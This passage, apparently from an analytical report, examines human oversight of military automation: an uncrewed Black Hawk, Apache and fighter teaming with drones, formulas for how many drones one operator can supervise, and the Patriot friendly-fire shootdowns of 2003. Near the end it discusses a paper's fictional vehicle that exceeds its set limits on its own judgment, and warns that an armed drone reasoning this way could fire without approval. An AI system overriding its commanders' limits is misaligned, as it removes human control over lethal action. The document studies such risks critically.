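In the fifth step, the software must assess the ground. The RUC-60 uses a long-range lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect obstacles early. In the November test, it also checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards.

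Accounts differ on how much MATRIX does on its own. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* describes software that acts fully independently, avoids threats in combat and carries out emergency procedures. TWZ's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test* calls the helicopter semi-autonomous and says it flies preset routes with a degree of obstacle avoidance. The published flights fit the second description better. At Yuma, for example, a person on the ground took control by radio when the scenario called for a threat near the landing site. The operator had the helicopter release its load and land nearby to collect a manikin representing a casualty.

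### Who does the rest of the crew's work

On a Black Hawk with a crew, the crew chief leans out of the window to guide the pilots over a load they cannot see, then watches how it hangs. The pilots decide whether a field is safe to land in and whether the trip is still worth making. The table shows who or what would do these jobs on a converted Black Hawk with nobody aboard.

| The crew's task | Who or what does it now |
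|---|---|
| Pre-flight checks | Software runs the checklist. Ground staff must find anything the sensors do not measure, such as a small leak. |
| Holding position over a load | Software |
| Attaching the load | Ground staff, as before |
| Watching the load in flight | Apparently nobody |
| Releasing the load | The tablet operator, for a load on a sling. In 2025, soldiers on board released the parachute loads. |
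| Judging a landing zone | Software checks slope and obstacles. A tablet operator at the site can look for other dangers; at an empty site, nobody can. |
| Handling an emergency | Software, according to the manufacturer |
| Looking after a casualty | Nobody on board. Medical staff on the ground can read the casualty's vital signs. |
| Refusing a task | The tablet operator, while the link works |

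The evidence is weakest for emergencies. DARPA always meant ALIAS to cope with failures of the aircraft's systems, according to Space Daily's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first unmanned flight* (2022). But the published results from the uncrewed flights include no serious failure, real or simulated.

A pilot's authority to refuse a mission is difficult to reassign because using it well also requires knowledge. A pilot who finds the landing zone full of civilians can turn back and explain the decision later. Software can reject a slope that exceeds its limit, but that check does not determine whether delivering water justifies the risk to people nearby. A tablet operator can refuse to send the helicopter, but one with little flight training may not recognise a good reason to refuse.

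### What pilots and tablet operators can see and order

Two pilots can look out of the windows, read the instruments and feel how the aircraft is moving. They can make the helicopter do anything it is capable of, and each can catch the other's mistakes. They get tired and disoriented, but they share the consequences of a bad decision with everyone else on board.

A single pilot with MATRIX has the same view and can still fly by hand. Lockheed Martin's *How Autonomous Black Hawks Will Transform Front-Line Resupply* quotes Jay Macklin of Sikorsky, a retired Black Hawk pilot, who says pilots can hand over the controls when they need to attend to the mission, for instance to launch drones. That would be useful in combat, but it also raises the risk of automation bias, since the pilot is busy with other tasks and no second pilot is there to notice what they miss.

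A tablet operator sees much less, unless the helicopter is close by. In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant who was not an aviator directed the OPV during Northern Strike, an exercise in Michigan. He had trained for less than an hour, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, he planned a resupply mission from 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. He then had the helicopter circle while soldiers on board made two parachute drops. During the exercise, soldiers also attached a 2,900-pound (1,315 kg) water tank to the helicopter as it hovered, and made six more hookups with rocket launch tubes.

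Ramsey Bentley of Sikorsky told TWZ that the system "really takes an operator, not a pilot". The exercise supports this claim only for giving the helicopter orders. TWZ reports that a safety pilot was on board for every flight, which Lockheed Martin's announcement omits. The Watch's *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025) explains that US airspace rules required one. The sergeant never had sole responsibility for the helicopter, so the exercise could not show what a novice would do in an emergency. A count of how often the safety pilot intervened would help, but neither the Army nor Sikorsky appears to have released one.

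Operators can set a route, change it during the flight, and order a landing or a hover at a chosen height. None of the published accounts describes a way to fly the helicopter by hand from the tablet. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth remotely flies Black Hawk helicopter*, the US defence secretary had a touchscreen and a live picture from a forward camera when he directed a Black Hawk from DARPA's headquarters in November 2025. A forward camera does not show the load, the tail or the ground directly below.

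Bentley pointed out that an operator standing near the helicopter has a better view of the load than the pilots do. But the operator would still have little time to react if the helicopter sank. Suppose it is hovering 10 feet above the ground while a six-foot soldier attaches a load beneath it. If it begins to sink at two feet per second, it will reach the soldier's head in two seconds. A pilot with a hand on the lever might stop it in that time, but an operator who has to find the right button on a screen almost certainly could not, so the soldier's safety depends on the software.

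The Army also describes a crew supervising from a secure ground station. Trained pilots with several screens would understand far more than a sergeant with a tablet, but they too would depend on a radio link.

### When the link fails

If the radio fails on a crewed Black Hawk, the pilots receive no new orders but can still see, decide and land. The same is largely true of a single pilot flying with MATRIX. But an operator who controls the helicopter from a tablet and loses the link can no longer tell what it is doing or stop it.

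The helicopter would keep flying if it lost its link to the operator. TWZ reports that the OPV does not need constant contact with an operator, and Near Earth Autonomy is designing the RUC-60 to work without continuous communications as well. This is sensible, since the Army wants these aircraft for flights into dangerous areas, where an enemy is likely to jam radios. But it also means the mission would continue with nobody overseeing it. At 100 knots, a flight of 70 nautical miles takes 42 minutes. If the link failed soon after take-off, the unit waiting for the supplies could move or come under attack during that time, and nobody could redirect the helicopter.

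Neither the Army nor Sikorsky seems to have published what the helicopter does after losing the link. Each of the obvious choices has a drawback:

- If it continues, it may deliver supplies to a place the unit has left.
- If it waits in the air for the signal to return, it uses fuel and exposes itself to attack.
- If it turns back with a casualty aboard, it may be flying away from the hospital.
- If it lands at once, the enemy may reach it first.

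The best choice depends on the cargo and the route, so the operator should make it before take-off and be able to see it on the tablet.

A second operator at the destination could restore contact over a short-range radio. Sikorsky already envisages one soldier loading and launching the helicopter and another taking command when it arrives. This would shorten the period without oversight, but it would add a transfer of control between two people who may be an hour's flight apart. It would help to require both to acknowledge the transfer, as in the *McCain*'s computer-assisted mode, except when the first operator is out of contact.

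### The case that automation reduces crew error

Flying a helicopter close to the ground is difficult, and people make fatal mistakes. Judson (2025) reported in *Back to basics* that the Army was overhauling its flight school after deadly crashes. DARPA hoped from the start that ALIAS would improve safety by reducing pilots' workload, and Flying's *A UH-60A Black Hawk Just Flew With No Pilot on Board* lists preventing accidents among the program's aims.

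The argument is plausible. The Army says that the fly-by-wire controls make the helicopter more stable and easier to handle in poor visibility. Bentley says that pilots need years to learn to hover over a load they cannot see, whereas the OPV holds the height the operator sets. Soldiers on the ground have told Sikorsky that the OPV is steadier than a helicopter with a human pilot. Auto GCAS software has also saved pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

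But this evidence comes largely from the manufacturer, and a steady hover doesn't show how often the helicopter would have accidents. A proper test would compare accidents per flight hour on similar missions, and the converted helicopters have flown far too little for that. Most of the uncrewed flying that Sikorsky and DARPA described in 2022 consisted of 2.4 hours at Yuma and 30 minutes at Fort Campbell.

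Better controls and automatic hovering would also help a helicopter that keeps both its pilots, so they are a stronger argument for an assistant than for removing the crew. The argument for removing the crew is that an enemy cannot kill people who are not on board. This holds even if helicopters without a crew crash more often. They might, because Sikorsky says the OPV has to meet additional requirements as an aircraft that carries people. The U-Hawk does not have to meet them, which may make it cheaper. But the crash rate still matters just as much for a casualty in the cabin or soldiers working under the rotor.

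Automation could also lead the remaining pilots to make new errors. Bainbridge's account of skill decay applies to sling loads, because pilots who leave the hovering to MATRIX for months will be out of practice if it fails with a load attached. The Army could have them fly some hookups by hand to stay in practice, but they would then make some of the errors that the automation would have prevented.

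## Commanding drones from Apache and fighter cockpits

A helicopter or fighter crew that commands a drone must also fly its own aircraft, unlike the soldier who directed a Black Hawk from a tablet. The conventional cockpit has screens, switches and radios laid out for a single aircraft. The drone adds another position to track, another camera feed, a radio link that can fail and sometimes more weapons.

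Armed forces call this manned-unmanned teaming. The US Army has two decades of experience with it in the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter, and fighter pilots have recently begun to try it with jet drones.

### Degrees of control

An Apache's two crew members sit one behind the other. One flies while the other, the copilot-gunner, mainly handles the sensors and weapons. The Army grades the crew's control over a drone by level. At level 2 the crew receives the drone's video, at level 3 it also aims the drone's camera, and at level 4 it also directs the drone's flight. According to Breaking Defense, a crew at level 4 can also launch the drone's missiles.

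Earlier Apaches could only receive video from drones. According to AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012), crews of an upgraded version steered an MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a large drone that can carry missiles, during the helicopter's operational test. Boeing was to make most of the upgraded Apaches by rebuilding older ones.

In its *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found that the Apache's radar and laser warning systems gave frequent and obvious false alarms. Pilots became complacent even about accurate warnings, and the threat displays were cluttered and contradicted each other. Crews already dealing with these problems have little attention left for commanding a drone.

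### Ten years with the Shadow

In the Army's first attempt, in Iraq in 2006, Apaches worked with a task force that flew armed and unarmed drones. A.T. Ball, the colonel in command, told Steckler that 80 percent of missions succeeded when aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked in teams. A mission succeeded if it killed the enemy without American casualties. Ball credited the improvement to the task force's freedom to modify its drones as needs changed.

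In the mid-2010s the Army put Apaches and RQ-7B Shadow drones under the same squadron commanders, because it wanted a substitute for its retiring scout helicopters and already owned Shadows. The Shadow is a small reconnaissance drone that runs on conventional software. Its ground operator could transfer control to the crew member in the Apache's front seat. Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* reports that the Army planned ten such squadrons.

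The Apache and the Shadow were badly matched. Steckler (2026), in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*, describes serving in one of these squadrons from 2016. Apache crews could launch at a moment's notice, but the Shadow was slow to launch and needed a good runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. It could not fly in winds that Apaches routinely handled, or in as much rain. It was also so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower, which was a serious fault because it scouted for helicopters that train to approach undetected.

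The cockpit connection also worked poorly, which Steckler blames on basic oversights such as the position of the antenna. When the link failed, busy crews had to turn away from the Apache's own sensors to troubleshoot it, and many had little interest in working with the Shadow. Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander explained that more reliable and lethal reconnaissance aircraft were available there.

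A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone, while aviation units saw it as a liability. This suggests that much of the problem came from the Shadow's new job. It had its own crew and a limited task with the infantry, but with the Apaches it had to keep up with a faster aircraft and needed attention from people who were already flying one.

Steckler is a critic arguing a case about Army culture, but the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, independently found similar faults in the Apache's connection to drones. DOT&E assessed the newest Apache in 2019 and called the effectiveness of its drone teaming "limited". Several organisations had to coordinate technical details precisely before each mission to share video. The cockpit interfaces, procedures and documentation were immature. An upgraded link did not always connect, and when it did, it worked no better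 than the old one. Pilots found the new Apache easier to use overall, so the difficulty was specific to working with drones. DOT&E recommended simpler interfaces and better training documents.

The radios remained an obstacle the following year. AIAA's *US Army Performed Crewed, Uncrewed Teaming Tests with AH-64 Apache, Two UAVs* (2021) says that engineers had to modify the radio software on the Apache, the Shadow and the Gray Eagle before all three could use the same type of signal in an October 2020 test.

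### Why some soldiers called it a success

The Army ended the Shadow pairing in 2025, but several accounts of drone teaming are favourable. The best comes from Lt. Col. Pat Davis, whose Apache battalion spent most of 2014 in Afghanistan. He told Breaking Defense that drones helped his crews in about 60 percent of the missions in which they fired directly at a target. The crews could see where they were going and whom they would attack well before they arrived.

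Davis was enthusiastic, but he spoke after a breakfast hosted by Boeing, which makes the Apache, and the details he gave are more informative. His crews mostly watched video from Gray Eagle drones. They aimed the drone's camera less often, and practised full control only in training before they deployed. His battalion had no drones of its own, and its crews encountered some by chance. The crews benefited from the drones while someone else did most of the work of flying them.

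Davis's and Steckler's accounts are largely compatible because Davis was judging a source of information, while Steckler was judging an attempt to make two aircraft fight as a permanent team. Davis's experience is good evidence for sending a drone's video to a cockpit, but it provides little evidence about whether a crew can supervise the drone.

Aviation Digest, the Army's aviation journal, described the tactics as "successfully maturing". The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its work with the Shadow. The squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but Steckler says it did so in an exercise arranged around the Shadow's limits. Officers who reported success were promoted, and those below them had no clear way to report failure. A favourable report from such a system is weak evidence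 unless it states the test conditions.

The Army is still pursuing drone teaming, which it calls the newest Apache's "most revolutionary feature", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army AH-64E V6 Apaches Validated in Massive Counter-Drone Drill* (2025). Crews at Fort Carson in Colorado now train with Gray Eagles. But Apaches far outnumber the available drones, and one soldier there said new pilots had read about teaming in handouts but never got to do it, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones to Fill Void*. Britain has also tried pairing Apaches with drones. Al Jundi's *UK Tests Apache Helicopter Integration with Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes drones that scout ahead and send target data to the crew, so that the Apache can fire from further away.

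### Ten pilots in a simulator

The Army studied the workload before most of this happened. *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) reports on ten Apache pilots who flew simulated missions over Afghan terrain in 2007, after two days of training. Each crew could use one drone, which also had an operator at a separate workstation. After every mission, the pilots rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much capacity a person has left for other tasks. The Army's limit for the upgraded Apache was 6 on this scale.

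| Average workload rating | Copilot-gunner | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ratings, with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Pilots' estimates for a similar mission without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert observers' ratings, with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The copilot-gunners thought the drone made their work slightly easier, a statistically significant difference. They said the extra sensor added tasks but made targets easier to find, and they had more time because they could stay further away. Durbin and Hicks concluded that the workload was tolerable.

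The observers, two Apache pilots with more than 3,000 flight hours each, thought the crews had much less capacity to spare. The observers could see all the displays and the enemy positions, and Durbin and Hicks note that observers often notice mistakes that pilots miss. Some copilot-gunners ignored radio calls, some asked for full control of the drone and then were too busy to take it, and others let the Apache's own targeting sensor drift until it could move no further.

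Eye-tracking data help explain why the sensor drifted. The copilot-gunners spent 49 percent of their time looking at the drone's video and 14 percent looking at the display for the Apache's sensor. On the one comparison mission without a drone, the share of time spent on the Apache display was 78 percent. The existing hand grips could steer either sensor, which can lead to mode confusion.

The drone did not noticeably reduce the time one crew member spent looking outside, which was 6 percent with the drone and 2 percent without it. The pilot in the other seat looked outside about three-quarters of the time, so the crew still had someone watching where the helicopter was going. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has no one to share these tasks with.

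The study's main weaknesses are its small sample, brief training, single comparison flight and use of a simulator, where nobody's life was at risk. It also tested a working link, which Apache crews often lacked later. It therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a two-person crew can use one drone when the connection is reliable and a ground operator is available. The Army still tests cockpit changes in a similar way. The U.S. Army's *Early Soldier feedback plays a vital role in user interface prototype testing* describes another ten Apache pilots trying out a display for detecting enemy drones.

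### A tablet in the F-22

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone, during a flight over Nevada. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, carried out the trial with Lockheed Martin and L3Harris, which supplied the radios. A tablet is quick to add to a fighter because the built-in displays can stay as they are. But it gives the pilot another screen to monitor, and the F-22 has no second crew member to help.

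The companies do not appear to have said how many commands the pilot gave or how long each took. The trial showed that an F-22 could send commands to a drone in flight, but it is still unclear whether its pilot could do so in combat.

Lockheed Martin gave a clearer account of roles in an earlier trial, in 2024. A battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two smaller jets, and the AI controlling those jets worked out how to fly the intercepts. The weapons were simulated. An L-39 has two seats, so a battle manager can leave the flying to someone else.

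The agents tested in F-16s are partly a preparation for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which include Anduril's YFQ-44A. Steckler cites a July 2026 Military Times report that the Air Force had used the YFQ-44A to complete the first live-fire test of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Steckler expects that aircraft of this size will soon be able to carry the computers and sensors they need, though small, cheap drones still cannot.

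One way to handle weapons approval is to give it to the crew of a separate command aircraft. In a test in Australia in December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone destroyed a target aircraft with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet fighter found and tracked the target, the drone moved into position, and the crew of an E-7A Wedgetail command aircraft authorised the shot. This kept a human in the loop for firing, with much looser supervision of the flying, and the fighter pilot did not have to make the decision. The Wedgetail's crew had time and large displays, but they depended on data from other aircraft's sensors.

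In war, approval could take much longer than in a test. Pilots told Steckler they had waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that waits for an hour uses fuel and still needs someone to watch it. Crews under attack can return fire without the usual clearance, but Steckler points out that there are no rules yet on whether an autonomous aircraft can ever act in self-defence. If it cannot, a pilot may have to approve a drone's shot while the pilot's own aircraft is under attack.

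### How many drones can one person supervise?

A simple model, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed for robots in the early 2000s, gives a first estimate:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each one needs) + 1.

If each drone can fly for 300 seconds without attention and then needs 60 seconds of it, an operator can attend to five others while the first flies alone, for a total of 300 ÷ 60 + 1 = 6 drones.

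In combat, a drone can be left alone for less time and needs more attention. If it can be left alone for only 60 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention, the total falls to 60 ÷ 40 + 1 = 2.5, or two whole drones. The model also assumes an operator with nothing else to do. If flying and fighting leave the pilot only 40 percent of the time for drones, multiplying by 0.4 reduces the six drones to two and the 2.5 to one.

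As a rough check, if each drone takes up 49 percent of a person's time, as in the simulator study, that person can supervise about two (1 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2) while doing nothing else. This estimate is probably too low, since the copilot-gunners often watched the video because it was useful, not because the drone needed help. But this matters less than it seems, because a pilot who stops watching the video to supervise more drones also knows less about what each drone's camera shows.

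The model's greatest weakness in combat is that it works with averages. Two drones that each need 40 seconds of attention in every 100 would keep an operator busy 80 percent of the time, so on average one operator could handle both. But if an enemy attacks both at once, the second drone waits 40 seconds for attention, and its problem is solved only after 80. If the problem had to be solved within 60 seconds, the drone is lost. Attacks, jamming and bad weather tend to affect several aircraft together, often including the pilot's own.

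The model also leaves out the time an operator needs to notice that a drone requires attention and to remember what it was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation of several identical drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent. Automation let operators leave a drone alone for longer, but they still had to work out what had happened in the meantime.

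### The operator as a handler

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes that people oversee opaque AI much as a soldier handles a dog. The handler cannot explain exactly why the dog behaves as it does but learns to recognise when it is likely to misbehave.

Under the proposal, handlers would not only practice with the finished AI but also take part while engineers train it, seeing its mistakes and trying to trick or break it. They would decide whether it was safe to use on a given mission, refuse if it was not, and answer for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

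The Shadow's history supports part of this. The squadrons that worked with the drone learned its limits well, and deciding to leave it behind was the kind of judgement a handler is supposed to make. By contrast, Apache crews trained in Alabama and drone operators in Arizona, which gave them little chance to get to know each other's aircraft. The proposal would also have required the Army to listen to the people who knew the Shadow best.

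But handlers need a stable partner, which pilots often lack. Davis's crews used whichever drone was available. Software can also change far faster than a dog, as the X-62A's agents did between flights. The proposal suggests assigning a person to a particular AI program and moving that program between airframes, so that losing a drone would not end the partnership. That would help only if engineers changed the program slowly or let the handler practise with each new version.

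Another difficulty is that a dog handler usually watches one dog and does little else, whereas a fighter pilot might have to supervise two or more drones while flying an aircraft. The proposal itself notes that networked systems can share a fault, so several drones might misbehave together. It is fair to hold handlers responsible for sending out a drone they had reason to distrust, but much less fair to blame them for failing to correct three that misbehave at once.

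The analogy could also lead pilots to become too attached to their drones. The paper describes a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A pilot who took similar risks to save a drone would defeat the purpose of using one.

### Limits set before the mission

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes reducing the need for supervision instead. A commander tells the machine what to achieve and why, sets limits on how it may do so, and lists the events it must report. Within those limits, the machine chooses its own actions. This approach is based on mission command, in which officers give subordinates a goal and leave the method to them.

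The paper illustrates this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the orders back before it leaves. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision once contact returns.

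In the formula, this approach increases the time a drone can be left alone. If it doubled that time in the combat example, from 60 seconds to 120, an operator with nothing else to do could supervise four drones instead of two. The busy pilot could still manage only one (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). To supervise two, the pilot would also need shorter exchanges with each drone, perhaps 20 seconds instead of 40 (0.4 × 7 = 2.8). Clear limits and a short list of things worth reporting might make both changes possible.

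The approach also suits aircraft whose links fail, as the Apache's did. But someone has to set sensible limits before take-off, and in the Apache tests even agreeing on the radio settings at that stage was laborious. Davis met drones by chance, which would have left no time to set limits. A drone must also be able to interpret its orders, which the Shadow could not do. The paper acknowledges that its approach requires more capable machines than today's and much better communication between them and their commanders.

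The story ends well, and the paper treats the vehicle's decision to exceed its risk threshold for the sake of the wider mission as good judgement. The software had to interpret its order when nobody could be reached, and the result was a longer drive, which is tolerable. An armed drone that reasoned in the same way might enter a forbidden area, or attack a target that nobody had approved, because it had calculated that the mission required it.

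Commanders would therefore need to specify which limits the software may stretch and which it may never cross. It might be allowed to exceed a planned journey time, for example, but never to fire without permission. A separate limit monitor could enforce a boundary or keep a weapon locked even if the AI misunderstood its orders. The monitor could not check whether the target was the right one, so a drone that lost contact before a person had approved its target would have to hold its fire, even if that meant losing the target or the drone.

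## The Patriot air defence system and its operators

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A Patriot crew that waits too long to fire may let a missile through, whereas a drone that has lost contact can hold its fire until a person approves the target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot ran on conventional software, not machine learning, but the case is closely relevant to AI because the software classified targets and could fire at them without a person's approval.

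### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts that the Army fielded the system in January 1984 with two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, operators still made the decisions, with slightly more computer help than the older Hawk missile system had given them. For automatic mode, engineers adapted the control logic of Safeguard, which the Army had briefly deployed in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles.

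Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in the lower, much more crowded air where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies suggested that its automatic rules were too "brittle" for this environment, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

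Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. A later version, PAC-3, added an interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it. Ballistic missiles leave a crew much less time to respond than aircraft do. For example, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 100 kilometres, while a missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second takes about 67. The interceptor's flight takes up part of that time.

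Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Experts argued for years about how many Scuds they had stopped, but the Army was still very confident in the system after the war. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper that applied the research on automation to air defence, and he urged the Army, without success, to be careful with automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training, although the software was now doing more of the work.

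### An engagement in each mode

A Patriot crew works in a control station connected to a radar and several missile launchers. Together these form a battery, or fire unit, which reports to a battalion headquarters. The operators see an aircraft or missile only as a symbol on a radar display, and the symbol already shows how the software has classified the object.

One input to that conclusion is Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. In 2003, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.

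| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The radar finds an object and follows it. | Same |
| Classify | Software labels the object by its flight path, other characteristics and IFF reply. | Same |
| Check | The crew compares the label with whatever else it knows. | Same, if there is time |
| Decide | The system holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. | The system fires unless an operator stops it. |
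| Intercept | An operator can still abort the missile in flight. | Same |

The human operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which they can influence the software's logic without taking over the whole engagement. They can, however, put the launchers on standby, which prevents any launch until someone returns them to ready.

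### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, got none, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

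The British inquiry's findings, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), point to several causes. One was that Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmed criteria for such missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado beginning its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

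The identification signals failed as well. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation is a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF only if they had known that theirs had failed. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the inquiry counted as a contributing factor, though a power failure might have stopped Mode 1 replies too.

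The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, much longer than the 1.1 seconds in the closest AI dogfights. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed that a missile was coming at them, and nothing in their training or on their display gave them a reason to wait.

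US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

It is less clear how large a part the crew played in the decision to fire. In the British account, the crew chose to launch. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, and in that mode the system would have fired unless the crew stopped it within a minute. The difference may not have mattered much here, since a crew that trusted the label would have allowed the launch either way.

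### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This added a human approval step by procedure alone, without any change to the software. In early April it failed, in a sequence that Hawley describes:

1. Electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
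2. The tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare to fire, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected position of the missile. There was no missile there, but there was an F/A-18.

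The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

This was mode confusion, as on the bridge of the *McCain*. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so an order that would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode launched a missile. The causes differ from those of the Tornado's loss. The misclassified object did not exist, so a working IFF reply from the Hornet might not have corrected the mistake. The battery was also in contact with headquarters, which gave the fatal order.

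An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. An abort was technically possible, but the director would first have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, and then that the target was false.

In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had first mistakenly tracked the fighter. An identification error on the ground can therefore endanger the battery's own crew, even if the battery never fires.

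### Few missiles among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The board found three broad weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The air defence systems of the different services could not reliably share data or match each other's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures were poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

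A simple calculation shows why the balance of friendly and enemy objects matters. Suppose that the software mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that makes about four false alarms. Alongside nine real missiles,

4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31 percent

of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a much larger war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, the share would be

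4 ÷ (4 + 900) ≈ 0.4 percent.

The software is equally accurate in both wars, but an operator who trusts every alarm does far more harm in the smaller one. The real result in Iraq was not much better than the one in the invented example. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Training crews to trust the system made sense for a mass attack but not for the war in Iraq, and the Army had not changed the training.

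### Does monitoring need more expertise than manual control?

Hawley argues that an operator needs more skill as a system becomes more automatic, contrary to a common assumption. Someone monitoring the system faces the out-of-the-loop problem and also has to decide whether the software is wrong. That requires knowing everything a manual operator knows about air defence, as well as how the software produces its results and when it tends to fail.

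In 2004, the general responsible for Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this problem. Simulators help, but trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in. He concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even with someone at the console. He also admits that he no longer knows what adequate training for the job would be.

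The Patriot cases add combat evidence for Bainbridge's argument about process plants, but they do not show that more expertise would have prevented either shootdown. An expert might well have questioned the Tornado's label or remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, yet would still have struggled without a radio picture of the surrounding airspace.

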